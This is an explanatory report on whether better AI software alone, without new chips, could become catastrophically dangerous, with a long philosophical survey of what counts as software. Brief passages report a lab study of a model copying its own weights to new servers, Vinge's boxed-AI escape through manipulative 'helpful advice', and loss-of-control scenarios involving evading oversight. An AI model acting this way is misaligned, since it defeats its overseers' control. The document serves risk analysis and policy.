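# Could software progress alone make AI catastrophically dangerous, and what counts as software?

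## The question and the terms it needs

Developers improve artificial intelligence (AI) systems either by running them on more and better computers or by finding better ways to use the computers they already have. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to guide, advances over the past decade came largely from bigger training runs, which needed more computing power. More recently, researchers have made gains by letting models work on a problem for longer and by training them to reason in explicit steps.

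Suppose that from some date onward nobody built another chip, and no AI system took control of machines it wasn't authorized to use. It is an open question whether AI software could still improve enough to be capable of causing a catastrophe. The answer matters for policy because some current rules base the precautions a developer must take on the amount of computation used to train its model. If better methods alone could make a system dangerous, those rules could miss it.

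### Chips, algorithms and weights

A chip is a small piece of electronic circuitry that does arithmetic. AI developers mostly use graphics processing units (GPUs) and tensor processing units (TPUs), which carry out many calculations at once. *Compute* is the amount of calculation available or used. Engineers usually count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers.

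An *algorithm* is a set of instructions for processing data and performing a task. In traditional software, programmers write the rules for the task itself, but in most current AI they write a learning algorithm, and a *neural network*, a web of simple connected units, learns the task from examples. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a *weight*. During a *training run*, the computer feeds examples to the network, measures its mistakes and adjusts the weights to reduce them. The first stage uses the most computation, taking weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The result is a model with billions or trillions of weights, which determine what it does.

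*Inference* is the use of a model after training, as when someone asks a chatbot to plan a trip. It also uses compute, and models that reason at length before answering use more. Developers use some of their compute for experiments that test research ideas. They also write *scaffolding*, ordinary programs that surround a model and let it use tools such as a web browser.

Looking up a name in a telephone directory shows the difference between a better machine and a better method. A clerk must find one name among a million printed in alphabetical order. Reading from the first page, the clerk will check about 500,000 names on average. A better machine is like a clerk who reads twice as fast and finishes in half the time. With a better method, the clerk reads at the original speed but opens the directory in the middle, sees which half must contain the name, and repeats this with that half. Twenty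 checks are always enough, because 2 multiplied by itself twenty times is a little over a million. A clerk reading from the first page would have to read about 25,000 times faster to do as well. Researchers can express gains from AI methods in the same way, as a *compute-equivalent gain*, which is the factor by which compute would have to rise under the old method to match what the new method achieves.

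That gain depends on the size of the job. With only 1,000 names, halving takes at most ten checks, compared with an average of 500 with the old method, which is a 50-fold gain. Halving also works only because somebody sorted the names beforehand, and some AI methods similarly depend on earlier work. In *distillation*, developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". This can be a cheap way to give a model new abilities, but because the teacher must exist first, distillation cannot directly advance the best systems, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out.

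### Three premises

Better methods alone could produce a catastrophic threat only if three things are true together:

1. Software can improve greatly on hardware that already exists.
2. Improvement of that size would produce capabilities able to cause a catastrophe.
3. AI systems with those capabilities could cause the catastrophe without a hardware takeover, meaning without gaining control of physical equipment that nobody gave them.

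Someone can accept any of these claims and reject the others. Software might stop improving early because good methods run out, or because finding and using them takes ever more compute. It might also improve a great deal in ways that leave the world fairly safe. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) pointed out that an ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, need not increase along with the abilities people care or worry about, such as solving scientific problems or waging war. He suspected that enough abilities would increase together to make the outcome important, but he regarded the strength of the link as an open question.

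A system with dangerous knowledge must also be able to affect something physical. In *What are the minimum conditions for software global catastrophe?* (2023), the writer David Wood proposed five conditions. The software must be able to influence events in the real world, if only through psychological pressure on people. It must have direct or indirect access to physical mechanisms that can seriously harm humans. It must operate in ways that people might fail to understand, be able to anticipate and counter their actions, and act quickly or stealthily enough that nobody switches it off in time. Wood deliberately did not require the continuation of Moore's Law, the long-running trend for chips to hold ever more circuitry. The dispute over the last premise is about whether software can have a route to physical mechanisms without a takeover.

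The premises concern what AI systems could do, not whether any system would do it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists a harmful propensity as a separate factor in loss of control, alongside sufficient capabilities and a deployment environment that gives a system the opportunity. A harmful propensity might come from a person who directs the system to do damage, or from training that went wrong.

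### New hardware and hardware takeover

"No new hardware" and "no hardware takeover" are easy to confuse. "New hardware" means chips or machines that did not exist at the start of the period under consideration. "Hardware takeover" has no settled use in the literature. In this report, it means that an AI system gains control of physical equipment it was not given, such as computers, chip factories or robots, even if that equipment is decades old.

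Hardware can be added without a takeover. If a company builds a data centre, fills it with that year's chips and runs its own model there, it has added hardware, but the company itself assigned the machines to the model.

A takeover can also happen with no new hardware. Wood recalls two malicious programs that did their damage through existing equipment: Stuxnet, which made centrifuges in Iran's nuclear enrichment facilities speed up and destroy themselves, and WannaCry, which disabled critical hospital equipment around the world in 2017. People wrote both programs and neither was an AI system, but an AI system that did the same thing on its own would have carried out a takeover without anyone manufacturing anything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a laboratory study in which a model copied code and weights, which the researchers had presented to it as its own, to "new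 servers". Those servers were new to the model but not necessarily newly built. Outside a laboratory, a model that copied itself onto computers nobody had assigned to it would have taken over hardware, even if the computers were old.

In a third kind of case, neither happens. A developer finds a better training method and applies it on chips the company has owned for years, and a malicious person uses the resulting model to learn how to make a weapon. The model controls nothing beyond the computers it already runs on. Cases like this make the question hard, although part of the answer depends on where one draws the disputed line between hardware and software, since the person builds the weapon with hands and tools.

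Under this definition, equipment that operators deliberately connect to an AI system does not count as taken over, whatever the system then does with it. If a grid operator lets an AI system control part of the power supply and the system causes a blackout, it has done harm without taking over any hardware. The more equipment people voluntarily connect to AI systems, the less a system would need a takeover to do damage.

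### Two grades of catastrophe

Some catastrophes would require much more of an AI system than others, so it helps to separate two grades. *Mass harm* is death or serious injury among very large numbers of people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the phrase in its glossary to describe what chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats could cause. An engineered disease that killed millions would be a clear case, even if governments kept functioning and eventually contained it.

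*Lasting loss of human control* means that one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Some experts consider this implausible, while others think it could lead to outcomes as severe as the marginalisation or extinction of humanity. The definition excludes the slower process in which people come to rely on AI for important decisions until they no longer make those decisions themselves.

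Loss of control and mass harm could each occur without the other, at least at first, and they require different abilities. To bring about loss of control, AI systems would need to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and stop people from taking countermeasures. A single act of mass harm might require none of these abilities if a person carried it out with advice from an AI system. An AI system acting alone might also need less to cause such harm. Nikos Helios, a reader of Wood's post, doubted that a system would have to anticipate human reactions at all, because it could start fifty plans at once and people might fail to stop one or two. His point is more persuasive for mass harm than for lasting loss of control, which requires the system to stay in control after people have had time to respond.

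### What earlier writers assumed about hardware

The idea that AI could improve itself to a dangerous degree predates current methods, and its early versions relied heavily on hardware. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. He reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He expected the first one to be very large and expensive. It would probably have to be "ultraparallel", with many parts working at once as neurons do, and he suggested connecting the parts by tiny radio transmitters. He estimated that simulating a whole brain might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per artificial neuron. He thought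 that if people could build a machine of ordinary human intellect, one that cost twice as much would probably be ultraintelligent.

Good expected the machine to improve itself physically as well. A science fiction story of the time had a machine refuse to design its successor for fear of losing its job. Good replied that the machine could still improve itself out of all recognition "by acquiring new equipment". He was unsure how much machinery was necessary, because neurons are unreliable and the brain may therefore perform far more operations than a computer with reliable parts would need for the same thinking.

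*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), an essay by the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge for a symposium co-sponsored by a NASA research centre, predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, based largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. Estimates of the remaining gap varied widely. At a workshop in 1992, a minority of participants thought that the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power, most thought that parity was ten to forty years away, and another minority thought that the gap could be as large as a factor of ten billion. Vinge also wrote that the prediction might fail because hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s and the runaway would never start.

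Yet Vinge expected software to come last. He thought writing it would involve many false starts, so self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. The decisive step would then be an advance in software on computers that were already more than adequate. Vinge also doubted that physical confinement would work. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. Over years of their own time, he argued, the prisoners could surely devise "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. This was an early version of the claim that a system could get its way through what it tells people, with no equipment beyond the computer it runs on.

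Chalmers wrote that the biggest bottleneck on the path to AI was "software, not hardware", because nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He therefore thought hardware trends were a poor guide to when AI would arrive. He also distinguished the intelligence explosion from a *speed explosion*, in which AI systems design faster processors, run on them, and so design the next ones sooner. If each doubling of speed takes two years of the designers' own working time, the first takes two calendar years, the next one year, the next six months, and the whole series adds up to four years. Chalmers called the two explosions logically independent, and an intelligence explosion does not have to depend on new chips, while a speed explosion depends on them entirely.

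His own argument needs each generation of AI to be better at designing AI in proportion to its greater intelligence. He saw diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to this. If a 10% gain in intelligence led to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on by halves, the endless series would raise intelligence by only about 21%. He did rely on hardware when he argued that the process would be fast, because he assumed that AI systems would run on hardware much faster than human brains. Since the comparison is with brains, this assumption does not strictly require chips to keep improving.

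Chalmers also conceded that most feedback loops in nature slow or stop when some resource runs short. He was thinking mainly of energy and money, and expected foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of AI. A fixed stock of chips would be a similar limit. Much of the current argument over a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up AI research with no added hardware, is about how soon that limit would slow progress. His phrase "the right algorithms" is harder to apply to a trained neural network, because its abilities lie in weights that took a great deal of compute to produce.

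## Ways of telling software from hardware

Whether a trained network's weights count as software depends on the definition of software. In everyday use, hardware is the machine and software is the instructions that make it work in a particular way. Philosophers and computer scientists have tried since the 1970s to make this distinction exact, and they still disagree. Their disagreement affects any claim about what software could do alone, because the same change may be a software improvement under one definition and new hardware under another.

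The meanings of the words have also changed. Rapaport (2023), in *Philosophy of Computer Science*, notes that in 1956 Richard Carhart used "software" for the people who operate a computer system and "hardware" for the system itself. Two years later the mathematician John Tukey used "software" for compilers and other aids to programming, in contrast to the "tubes, transistors, wires, tapes and the like" of the machine. Tukey counted tapes as hardware, although a tape might hold nothing except a program. Earlier computers were even harder to divide into software and hardware. Operators set up ENIAC, an electronic computer of the 1940s, partly by plugging in cables, and a blog post from the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, treats its plugboard as something that could count as either.

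### Three test cases

A criterion that can classify only a laptop and a word processor is not much help, since nobody disputes those. Three ordinary components are harder to classify.

A processor can carry out only a fixed list of basic operations, such as adding two numbers or copying a number from one place to another. This list is its *instruction set*. In many processors a single instruction sets off several smaller steps inside the chip, and *microcode* is the stored list of those steps. Manufacturers can often correct microcode after selling the chip, but hardly anyone else can write it.

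*Firmware* is a program that a manufacturer stores in a device to control it, such as the one that runs a washing machine. Some devices store it in memory that can't be rewritten, but many current ones use rewritable memory. Only rewritable firmware serves as a test case here.

A *field-programmable gate array* (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits engineers can rewire after manufacture. It contains many small logic units and a grid of possible connections between them. An engineer loads a file, the *configuration*, which sets electronic switches that determine what each unit does and which units connect. The engineer can even configure the chip as a processor that runs programs. The blank chip is clearly hardware, but the configuration is hard to classify.

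### Abstract or physical

The most familiar criterion is that hardware is physical and software is abstract, meaning that it has no location or weight, just as a number has none. The best argument for this criterion is that people can reason about programs without thinking about any machine. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* gives the example of a program that adds an item to the front of a list and then removes the front item. The result is the original list, whatever equipment stores it.

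The philosopher James Moor pointed out a counterexample in 1978, which is that programs were once sequences of lever pulls and pushes, and these happen at a particular place and time. *What is Software?* (Suber, 1988) raises a related difficulty. Instructions that exist only in someone's mind do not direct a machine. Once somebody puts them on punched cards or magnetic tape, they take part in the machine's physical operation, and it is hard to see why they are not hardware.

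The US government ran into this problem in the 1990s. The State Department allowed the export of Bruce Schneier's book *Applied Cryptography*, which included the source code for several encryption methods, but refused permission to export a floppy disk with the same code. Colburn (1999) points out in *Software, Abstraction, and Ontology* that opponents of the restrictions saw software as text, which anyone may distribute, while regulators saw it as a mechanism that belonged with missiles and bombs.

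Colburn calls software a "concrete abstraction". He distinguishes its *medium of description*, text in a formal language, from its *medium of execution*, circuits and semiconductors. In one of his examples, a program called a compiler translates the statement *c = a + b* into three simpler instructions: copy the value of *a* into a storage slot in the processor, add the value of *b*, and copy the result to *c*. Another program, the assembler, translates those into three strings of 32 ones and zeros each. All three versions are still descriptions. The program becomes physical when someone, or nowadays another program, puts the computer's memory elements into matching states. Early programmers did this by flipping switches up for one or down for zero.

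Colburn then used the mind-body problem, the puzzle of how thoughts relate to the brain, to explain how the description relates to the electrical events. He rejected the idea that they are identical, because limitless physical states could stand for a one or a zero, including holes in paper tape and the positions of gears. He also rejected the idea that they act on each other, since a formal system has no causal power. He preferred a version of "pre-established harmony", the theory that God makes mind and body run in step like two clocks that never touch. He argued that computing doesn't need God to explain this harmony, because engineers spent years designing processors and translators to agree.

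The philosopher Nurbay Irmak objects that Colburn's account makes software contradictory. If abstract things lack a place and time and concrete things have both, nothing can be both abstract and concrete. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Irmak calls software an abstract artifact because it has a history but no location. Rapaport asks whether Colburn has described one thing with two sides or two separate things.

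A more practical problem in sorting components is that hardware also has a medium of description. According to the Foresight Institute post, the first "silicon compiler" dates from 1979, and anyone designing a complex chip today is better off using a special design language. A chip design is therefore text, and the finished chip is its physical counterpart. Microcode, firmware and FPGA configurations also have both sides. Colburn's account explains why people can treat the same program as text and as mechanism, but it does not separate a computer's software from its hardware.

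### Ease of change

Moor thought the distinction had practical value but no deeper basis, and he called it one of the "myths" of computer science. His definition, which Rapaport quotes word for word, is relative to a particular person and a particular computer system. Software is the programs that can run on the system and whose instructions the person can change. Hardware is the rest of the system.

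A component may therefore be software for one person and hardware for another. Rapaport gives the example of a Java program. It is software for the programmer who wrote it, but on Moor's definition it is hardware for a user who doesn't know Java or has no access to the code. Conversely, if a programmer can rewire a computer, the wiring that holds its program is software for that programmer, even though it is physical.

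This view explains why competent people can classify the same component differently without either being wrong. A software developer may treat machine code and the processor that runs it as hardware, while a circuit engineer may be inclined to call many physical parts of the machine software. The view also fits the history. The engineer Frank Vahid, whom Rapaport quotes, wrote in 2003 that the frequently changing programs "became distinguished from the unchanging hardware on which they ran". Vahid thought that programmable chips were reversing this separation by making once inflexible hardware "soft".

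A drawback of Moor's definition is that the boundary between software and hardware moves whenever someone gains a skill or loses a password. A locked application on a phone counts as hardware for the phone's owner, which is not what people usually mean by the word. And if an AI system takes the place of the person in the definition, more of its computer becomes software as the system learns to change more of it. A ban on "new hardware" that relied on this definition would cover less as the system improved.

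For Suber, software must be easy to change, not just easy to replace. He remarks that people can swap light bulbs, rubber feet and disk drives as readily as disks, but nobody would call a light bulb software for that reason. Ease of change, on his account, is a matter of degree. Programmers can rewrite a magnetic disk more easily than a punched card, where someone would have to fill the holes.

If ease of change is a matter of degree, one option is to grade components by how much time and effort they take to change, rather than draw a single line between software and hardware. The scale would run from the electrical states that change during a calculation to the shape of the silicon, which takes a factory to change. This approach suits *neuromorphic* chips, which imitate networks of nerve cells. The strengths of the connections in such a chip may change as it runs, so it is hard to separate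 the physical device from what programmers adjust.

Speed of change alone would misclassify memory, which is hardware even though its contents change constantly. The reference article *Hardware and Software* avoids this by separating a machine's state from its form. A light switch alternates between on and off, but people rarely change its parts. A program normally stays the same while it runs, but people can easily change it between runs.

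Even with that repair, judging a change by effort and judging it by time can give opposite results. Loading a new FPGA configuration is quick, but writing a good one takes longer, and ACM Queue's *Blurring Lines Between Hardware and Software* says that the programmer "needs to be a skilled hardware designer". Microcode is an extreme case, because an update installs quickly but normally only the manufacturer can produce one. Any graded criterion has to specify whose effort counts, and whether that includes designing the change or only installing it.

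### Pattern

Suber first proposed that software is simply pattern, meaning any definite structure, regular or not. This seemed too broad because it included random noise and ordinary data, such as the text of the Gettysburg Address in a word processor. He then tried limiting software to patterns that a machine can read and execute, but he found that neither condition excluded anything and returned to his original formulation.

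Execution is hard to use as a test for software. Random bits crash a computer, but a crash is still a physical effect of the pattern on the machine, and some programs crash on purpose to exit. A program that adds 2 and 2 and gets 5 has executed badly, but it is plainly software. To deny that a crash is a real execution, one would have to appeal to what the programmer wanted, and Suber did not want to assume that all software has a programmer.

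For a machine to read a pattern, the pattern must have a physical form that suits the machine and be in the machine's language. Suber argued that every pattern can meet both requirements in principle. Any pattern can take some physical form, and digital symbols can reproduce a continuous pattern, such as a photograph, as accurately as one likes. For any finite string of symbols, a clever enough person could invent a language and a machine for which that string would be an interesting program. On this argument, all patterns are software, including the arrangement of stars in the Milky Way. Suber accepted that this applies to machines too: "Hardware, in short, is also software, but only because everything is."

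This definition is broad, but Suber used it to identify two sources of software's softness. People can alter software, and its pattern does not depend on any particular material. He called the second property *liftability*: people can copy the pattern from a disk to punched cards, or into a computer's working memory, which happens every time a program runs. Liftability also comes in degrees. Someone could reproduce the shape of a steel L-shaped brace in rye bread, but the copy wouldn't hold up a shelf. Similarly, a program's pattern could take many forms that a particular computer could not read. Suber thought that hardware is usually liftable too, but that people can rarely alter it as they alter a program.

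His other useful idea is that whether something is software or data depends on whether it controls the machine. Suppose a disk holds two editing programs, each able to erase the other. Whichever one the computer runs first is the software, and the other is data at that moment, though neither pattern has changed. This will matter for neural network weights, which a program reads as numbers but which determine what the network does.

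Rapaport objects to the step from "all software is text" to "all text is software". He asks what it would mean to execute a chapter of his book, which contains no instructions. Suber could reply that someone could design a machine to do something when it read the chapter, but most of what the machine did would then come from its designer. Suber concedes that patterns differ greatly in how near they are to running. Some can run immediately, some need a routine translation, and others would need machines that nobody knows how to build. That difference is the important one for judging what software could do with existing equipment, but Suber's definition leaves it out. His definition classifies all three test cases as software, along with the washing machine.

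### Instructions and the machine that reads them

The philosopher William Duncan accepts that "abstract against physical" is too crude, but unlike Moor and Suber, he thinks a finer set of categories restores a real distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his definitions. A *specification* is an expression that sets the conditions under which something is correct. An *artifact* is a physical thing that somebody made to serve a function and that a community recognises as serving it. Software is a set of instructions in a programming language that act as specifications for an artifact able to read them. Hardware is an artifact whose function is to carry out the specified computation.

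The best reason to accept Duncan's definitions is that they match how engineers diagnose faults, which is by judging the machine against its program. Suppose a calculator displays 5 for 2 + 2. If the program contained an instruction to add an extra 1, the calculator worked correctly and the program has a bug. If the program was correct and a circuit failed, the machine malfunctioned. Engineers need to know which of these happened before they can repair anything.

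Applied strictly, his condition that the artifact must be able to read the instructions makes an FPGA configuration software for the FPGA, but it excludes the design of an ordinary chip as software for that chip. An FPGA reads its configuration. A chip design is a specification too, since engineers judge a finished chip by it, but the finished chip does not read it. The factory used the design to make the chip, which could work even if every copy of the design were lost. Somebody who wanted to count chip designs as software would have to argue that they are software for the factory's machines.

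Some devices act as both software and hardware, which is a difficulty for Duncan's definitions. When an engineer configures an FPGA as a processor, the configuration is a specification that the blank chip reads, and the configured chip is an artifact that carries out other programs. The configuration is therefore software in relation to the chip beneath it and part of the hardware in relation to the programs above it. Other philosophers, such as Giuseppe Primiero, generalise this. He divides a computing system into six levels: intention, specification, algorithm, program text, machine code and physical execution. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of this approach, no single level fixes where software ends, because only the whole hierarchy defines the system. Duncan's definitions still hold, but they describe a relation between two things and cannot sort components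 one at a time.

### Separability from a physical copy

In a 2022 paper on the forward-forward algorithm, a training method, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton discussed an assumption behind nearly all computing, that engineers should be able to run the same program or set of weights on a different physical copy of the hardware. He called knowledge stored this way immortal, because it survives the loss of the machine. This is a stricter requirement than Suber's liftability, since the pattern must do the same work on the other hardware as well as be possible to write down there.

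Hinton described an alternative that he called *mortal computation*. Manufacturers now spend money and energy making every chip of a given type behave identically. They could instead let the chips vary and have each one learn settings that exploit its own peculiarities. Such chips might be much cheaper and use much less power. But the settings would be useless on any other chip, so the knowledge would be lost with the machine. Another machine could acquire similar abilities only through training, for example by distillation.

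A mortal computer's settings change easily and form a definite pattern, so they look like software under Moor's and Suber's definitions. But nobody can run them on another machine, so by Hinton's criterion the computer has no separate software. If advanced AI ever ran mainly on such computers, it would make much less sense to talk about improving software while leaving the hardware alone. Current AI chips, however, are digital, so engineers can copy weights from one to another.

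The mathematician and philosopher Johannes Kleiner, in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024), places the boundary more exactly, at the instruction set. Processors with the same instruction set can run the same programs even if their circuits differ, so chip designers can change anything below the instruction set without programmers needing to know. This is a strong argument because the instruction set is a published agreement between two industries and does not depend on anyone's skill.

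Drawing the line at the instruction set also puts microcode on the hardware side, because microcode is how a processor carries out its instructions. Microcode is still separable in Hinton's sense, since a manufacturer can load the same microcode into every chip of one model. An FPGA configuration does not run on top of an instruction set. If an engineer configures the chip as a processor, the configuration creates the instruction set, so it also falls on the hardware side. Firmware consists of ordinary instructions and is software under both views.

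Kleiner's line is weak because manufacturers can move it. A company might add an instruction for a common calculation, turning what used to be a small program into a single step inside the processor. The computer scientist Russ Abbott draws the line lower, at the bit. In *The Bit (and Three Other Abstractions) Define the Borderline*, he argues that the bit bridges the material and the abstract, because hardware implements it physically and programs treat it as a symbol. If everything made of bits is software, microcode and FPGA configurations move back to the software side.

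### Levels that can stand on their own

In *Software in the natural world* (2024), Fernando Rosas and colleagues drew on the study of complex systems to ask when a large-scale description of a system is self-contained, as a description of a running program seems to be. Someone who knows what a word processor is doing can predict what will appear on the screen when a user presses a key, and knowing the position of every electron would not improve the prediction.

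They made this precise with information theory. Let *X* be the detailed description of a system and *Z* a coarser one calculated from it. The coarse description is *informationally closed* if its own past predicts its future as well as the detailed past does:

*I*(past of *X*; future of *Z*) = *I*(past of *Z*; future of *Z*)

Here *I* stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. *Computational closure* is a related condition on how the system moves between states. Each level has an abstract machine, and each state of that machine groups together all the histories that lead to the same predictions. The coarse level is computationally closed if its machine is a simplified version of the detailed one, so that one can follow its steps without looking at the detailed level.

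This criterion has an advantage over the others because it does not depend on who is looking or what anybody intended. It even allows software in nature, and Rosas and colleagues found comparable levels in standard models from physics and neuroscience. But it does not separate software from hardware as engineers use the words, because a computer has many such levels and engineers call some of them hardware. A processor's logic gates, for example, can be described without following individual electrons. The levels are also not completely independent, because a faulty memory chip can change a program's result in a way that nobody could have predicted from the program.

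In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2024), Michael Timothy Bennett argues that software is only a state of hardware. What a program does depends on the hardware that interprets it, so the same string of symbols may do something else, or nothing, on another machine. He compares the belief that software is separate from hardware to the belief that the mind is separate from the body, and concludes that claims about a superintelligent program considered apart from its hardware are not objective.

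Colburn borrowed his solution from the dualists in the same debate, and Bennett rejects their dualism. Both, however, describe programming a machine as putting its memory into a certain state. They differ because Colburn thought talk of programs could not be reduced to talk of physical states, since so many different states could embody the same program.

Bennett's argument is an objection to a program that would be equally intelligent on any computer. It is a much weaker objection to a program that becomes more capable on one kind of computer while the computer stays the same. If the interpreter doesn't change, any difference in behaviour on the same inputs must come from the configuration. Someone who accepts Bennett's claim can therefore restate the original question without the word "software" by asking how much the behaviour of existing machines could change if people, or the machines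 themselves, found better configurations.

### How the criteria sort the test cases

The verdicts below apply each criterion to the stored microcode, the stored firmware and the FPGA configuration.

| Criterion | Microcode | Rewritable firmware | FPGA configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract or physical | Both | Both | Both |
| A given person can change it (Moor) | Software for the manufacturer, hardware for almost everyone else | Software for the maker and skilled owners, hardware for other users | Software for engineers with the right tools, hardware for other users |
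| Effort and time | Quick to load, extremely hard to write | Quick to load, moderately hard to write | Quick to load, hard to write |
| Pattern (Suber) | Software | Software | Software |
| Instructions that an artifact reads (Duncan) | Software | Software | Software for the blank chip, but part of the hardware for programs that run on it |
| Separable from one physical copy (Hinton) | Software | Software | Software, unless someone tuned it to one chip's peculiarities |
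| Above the instruction set (Kleiner) | Hardware | Software | Hardware |
| Self-contained level (Rosas and colleagues) | Yes, like the logic gates below it | Yes, like the logic gates below it | Yes, like the logic gates below it |
| State of the hardware (Bennett) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Rewritable firmware is fairly easy to classify, since under Moor's definition it is hardware only for people who cannot change it. The main dispute is over microcode and FPGA configurations, which count as software if the term covers anything people can load into a finished machine, but not if it covers only what they write for a processor that already exists. Most of the criteria favour the broader meaning. The instruction set is the main reason to prefer the narrower one, but even under that meaning a company could change how its processors work without manufacturing anything.

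### When a changed machine is still the same one

Classifying a component as hardware does not settle whether it is *new* hardware. The answer also depends on individuation, meaning whether today's component counts as the same one that existed last year. Someone could settle every classification above and still not know whether a reconfigured FPGA breaks a ban on new hardware.

Rapaport's discussion of Turing machines helps distinguish software from hardware. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows a fixed table of rules. Rapaport writes that changing the table would produce a different Turing machine, because the table is what makes it the machine it is. A *universal* Turing machine, however, reads a program from a tape, so it remains the same machine when the tape changes, just as a smartphone remains the same phone when its owner installs a new application.

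Software is harder to tell from hardware in physical machines because people can identify a machine either by its material or by what it does. Rapaport quotes a 1953 description of an automatic dishwasher with its sequence of operations built into the wiring. If someone rewired it to change the sequence, it would still be the same dishwasher by its material, but by its function it would be a different machine, just as a Turing machine with a new table would be.

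Suppose a company owns a thousand FPGAs when chip production stops, and a year later its engineers reconfigure them all as processors that run neural networks much faster. The company has no new hardware if hardware must be newly made to count as new, but it has a thousand new processors if doing something new is enough. The first definition is easier to check, because an inspector could count chips and compare serial numbers. But under that definition, a company that replaced one broken chip with an identical one from a later production run would have new hardware and no additional computing power. Someone concerned with capability may want to hold total compute fixed instead of the particular chips.

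Suber discusses at length what makes two programs the same. If a program is nothing but its pattern of bits, changing a single bit makes a new program. That is sometimes right, as when the bit works like the word "not" in a sentence. But people also say that two disks hold the same program when the patterns differ throughout, for instance because a compiler translated one version for a different computer. A later version may use a more elegant algorithm, run faster or need less memory, and still give the same output for every input. Suber suggests that when people call such versions the same program, they mean that somebody designed both for the same purpose. But he is reluctant to make purpose part of the definition of software, because he wants to leave room for software that nobody designed.

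Irmak holds that a program begins to exist when someone conceives and implements it, and lasts until every copy is gone, its authors are dead and nobody else remembers the algorithm. A mortal computer's learned settings last a much shorter time, because they are lost when that one machine breaks.

Identifying software by its purpose is more useful for measuring progress than identifying it by its exact bits. Calculating a compute-equivalent gain requires specifying what counts as the same result from the old method and the new one, but the two programs need not share any code. Developers may still call a neural network the same model after many rounds of training have changed every one of its weights. On a strict bit-by-bit view, each round produces a new piece of software that runs on the same chips.

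## Which parts of an AI system are software

Training a large AI model requires a training algorithm, data, code that makes the chips work efficiently, the chips themselves, a network that connects them, and a building with power and cooling. Training then produces the model's weights. The training algorithm is software by almost any definition, because a programmer could write it on paper and run it on many kinds of computer. The finished data centre is hardware, because it is a collection of machines. The other parts are harder to classify.

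Published definitions do not settle which parts of an AI system are software, partly because their writers had other purposes. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines compute as the hardware, software (such as data management programs) and infrastructure needed to develop and deploy AI systems. A footnote elsewhere uses the term more narrowly, to mean either the number of calculations a processor can perform or the chips alone. Under the broad definition, holding compute fixed would also freeze some of the software that might improve. Defining compute as a number of calculations avoids that problem. The glossary also defines an AI model as "a computer program".

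### Code for one chip, networks and chip designs

Programmers write some code for a single type of chip, to make a common calculation run as fast as possible. This code is software because it is text that can be copied easily and changed without a factory, but unlike most software, it may be useless on any other chip. Prytkova and Vannuccini (2020) argue in *On the Basis of Brain* that efficiency depends on the algorithm and the device together. Engineers can handle more of a task's complexity in the circuit and keep the algorithm simple, or do the reverse. If better code makes one company's chips run a model twice as fast, that is a software gain, but a company with different chips may gain nothing from it.

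The network that joins the chips includes both hardware, such as cables and switches, and software, such as the programs that divide a training run among the chips and schedule the exchange of results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that better ways of spreading work over several processors, servers or data centres have made many projects less dependent on large central facilities. Suppose a developer owns two data centres already joined by a fast link. The developer might be able to combine them, by changing programs alone, for a training run that neither could finish in a reasonable time. That would be a software improvement, whereas laying a faster cable between them would add hardware.

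A chip design is text, like a program, but an existing computer can only simulate the new chip, usually far more slowly than the chip itself would run. The design does almost nothing for AI until a factory makes the chip. It is software if we judge by its form, but a step towards new hardware if we judge by what it takes to use it.

### Training data

Training data is information that a developer can copy and edit, but it contains few instructions for the computer. Growth economists sometimes separate *ideas*, which are instructions for making something, from *data*, which is all other information. Under that distinction, most training data would not be software. But changing the data changes what the trained model does, just as changing a program's text changes what it does.

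Data can also be a product of compute. Developers increasingly train on *synthetic data* generated by algorithms or simulations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who used distillation to make other models highly capable with as few as 1,000 examples from leading models. Those examples might fit in a small file, but they come from models that took a great deal of compute to train.

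### The status of weights

Weights are the hardest part of an AI system to classify. They can be copied like any other file, which suggests they are software. But nobody wrote them as instructions, and producing them requires compute for a training run, which both suggest they are something else.

One reason to count model weights as software is that they can be copied and reused. Many developers publish weights for anyone to download, and a person with the file and suitable chips can run the model without the training algorithm, data or data centre that produced it. The second developer to use a set of weights pays almost none of the cost of making them.

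In *AI Is Not Software* (2024), David Manheim, who writes about AI risk, used the second fact to argue for the opposite answer. He accepted that the code that trains a model is software, but said the model is a huge set of numbers that no human chose or has seen, and he described the training algorithm as "growing" it. He also argued that people fix models differently from ordinary programs. If an ordinary program misbehaves, someone with the source code can find the mistake and correct it. Developers whose model misbehaves usually train it further or change the instructions they type into it. They leave alone the training data and algorithm, which are the nearest thing the model has to source code. He compared models to wedding photographs, which people take, edit and store with software but do not call software.

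Some readers replied that weights are data, but that an AI system also includes the program that uses them. Others rejected the argument. One wrote that running a model is executing code, and that a program can contain data, give random results, be hard to interpret or have no human author. On this view, Manheim had described well-written traditional software and treated its features as requirements for all software.

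The comparison with photographs is the weakest part of his case. Another reader observed that people normally use weights by running them on some input, which nobody does with a photograph, so weights are closer to code than most data is. A further reply pointed out that a programmer could write every weight into a program's text as a constant. The program would be enormous, but it would give the same answers. If moving the numbers from one file to another can turn weights into code, then whether something is code or data is a poor test of whether it could improve without new chips.

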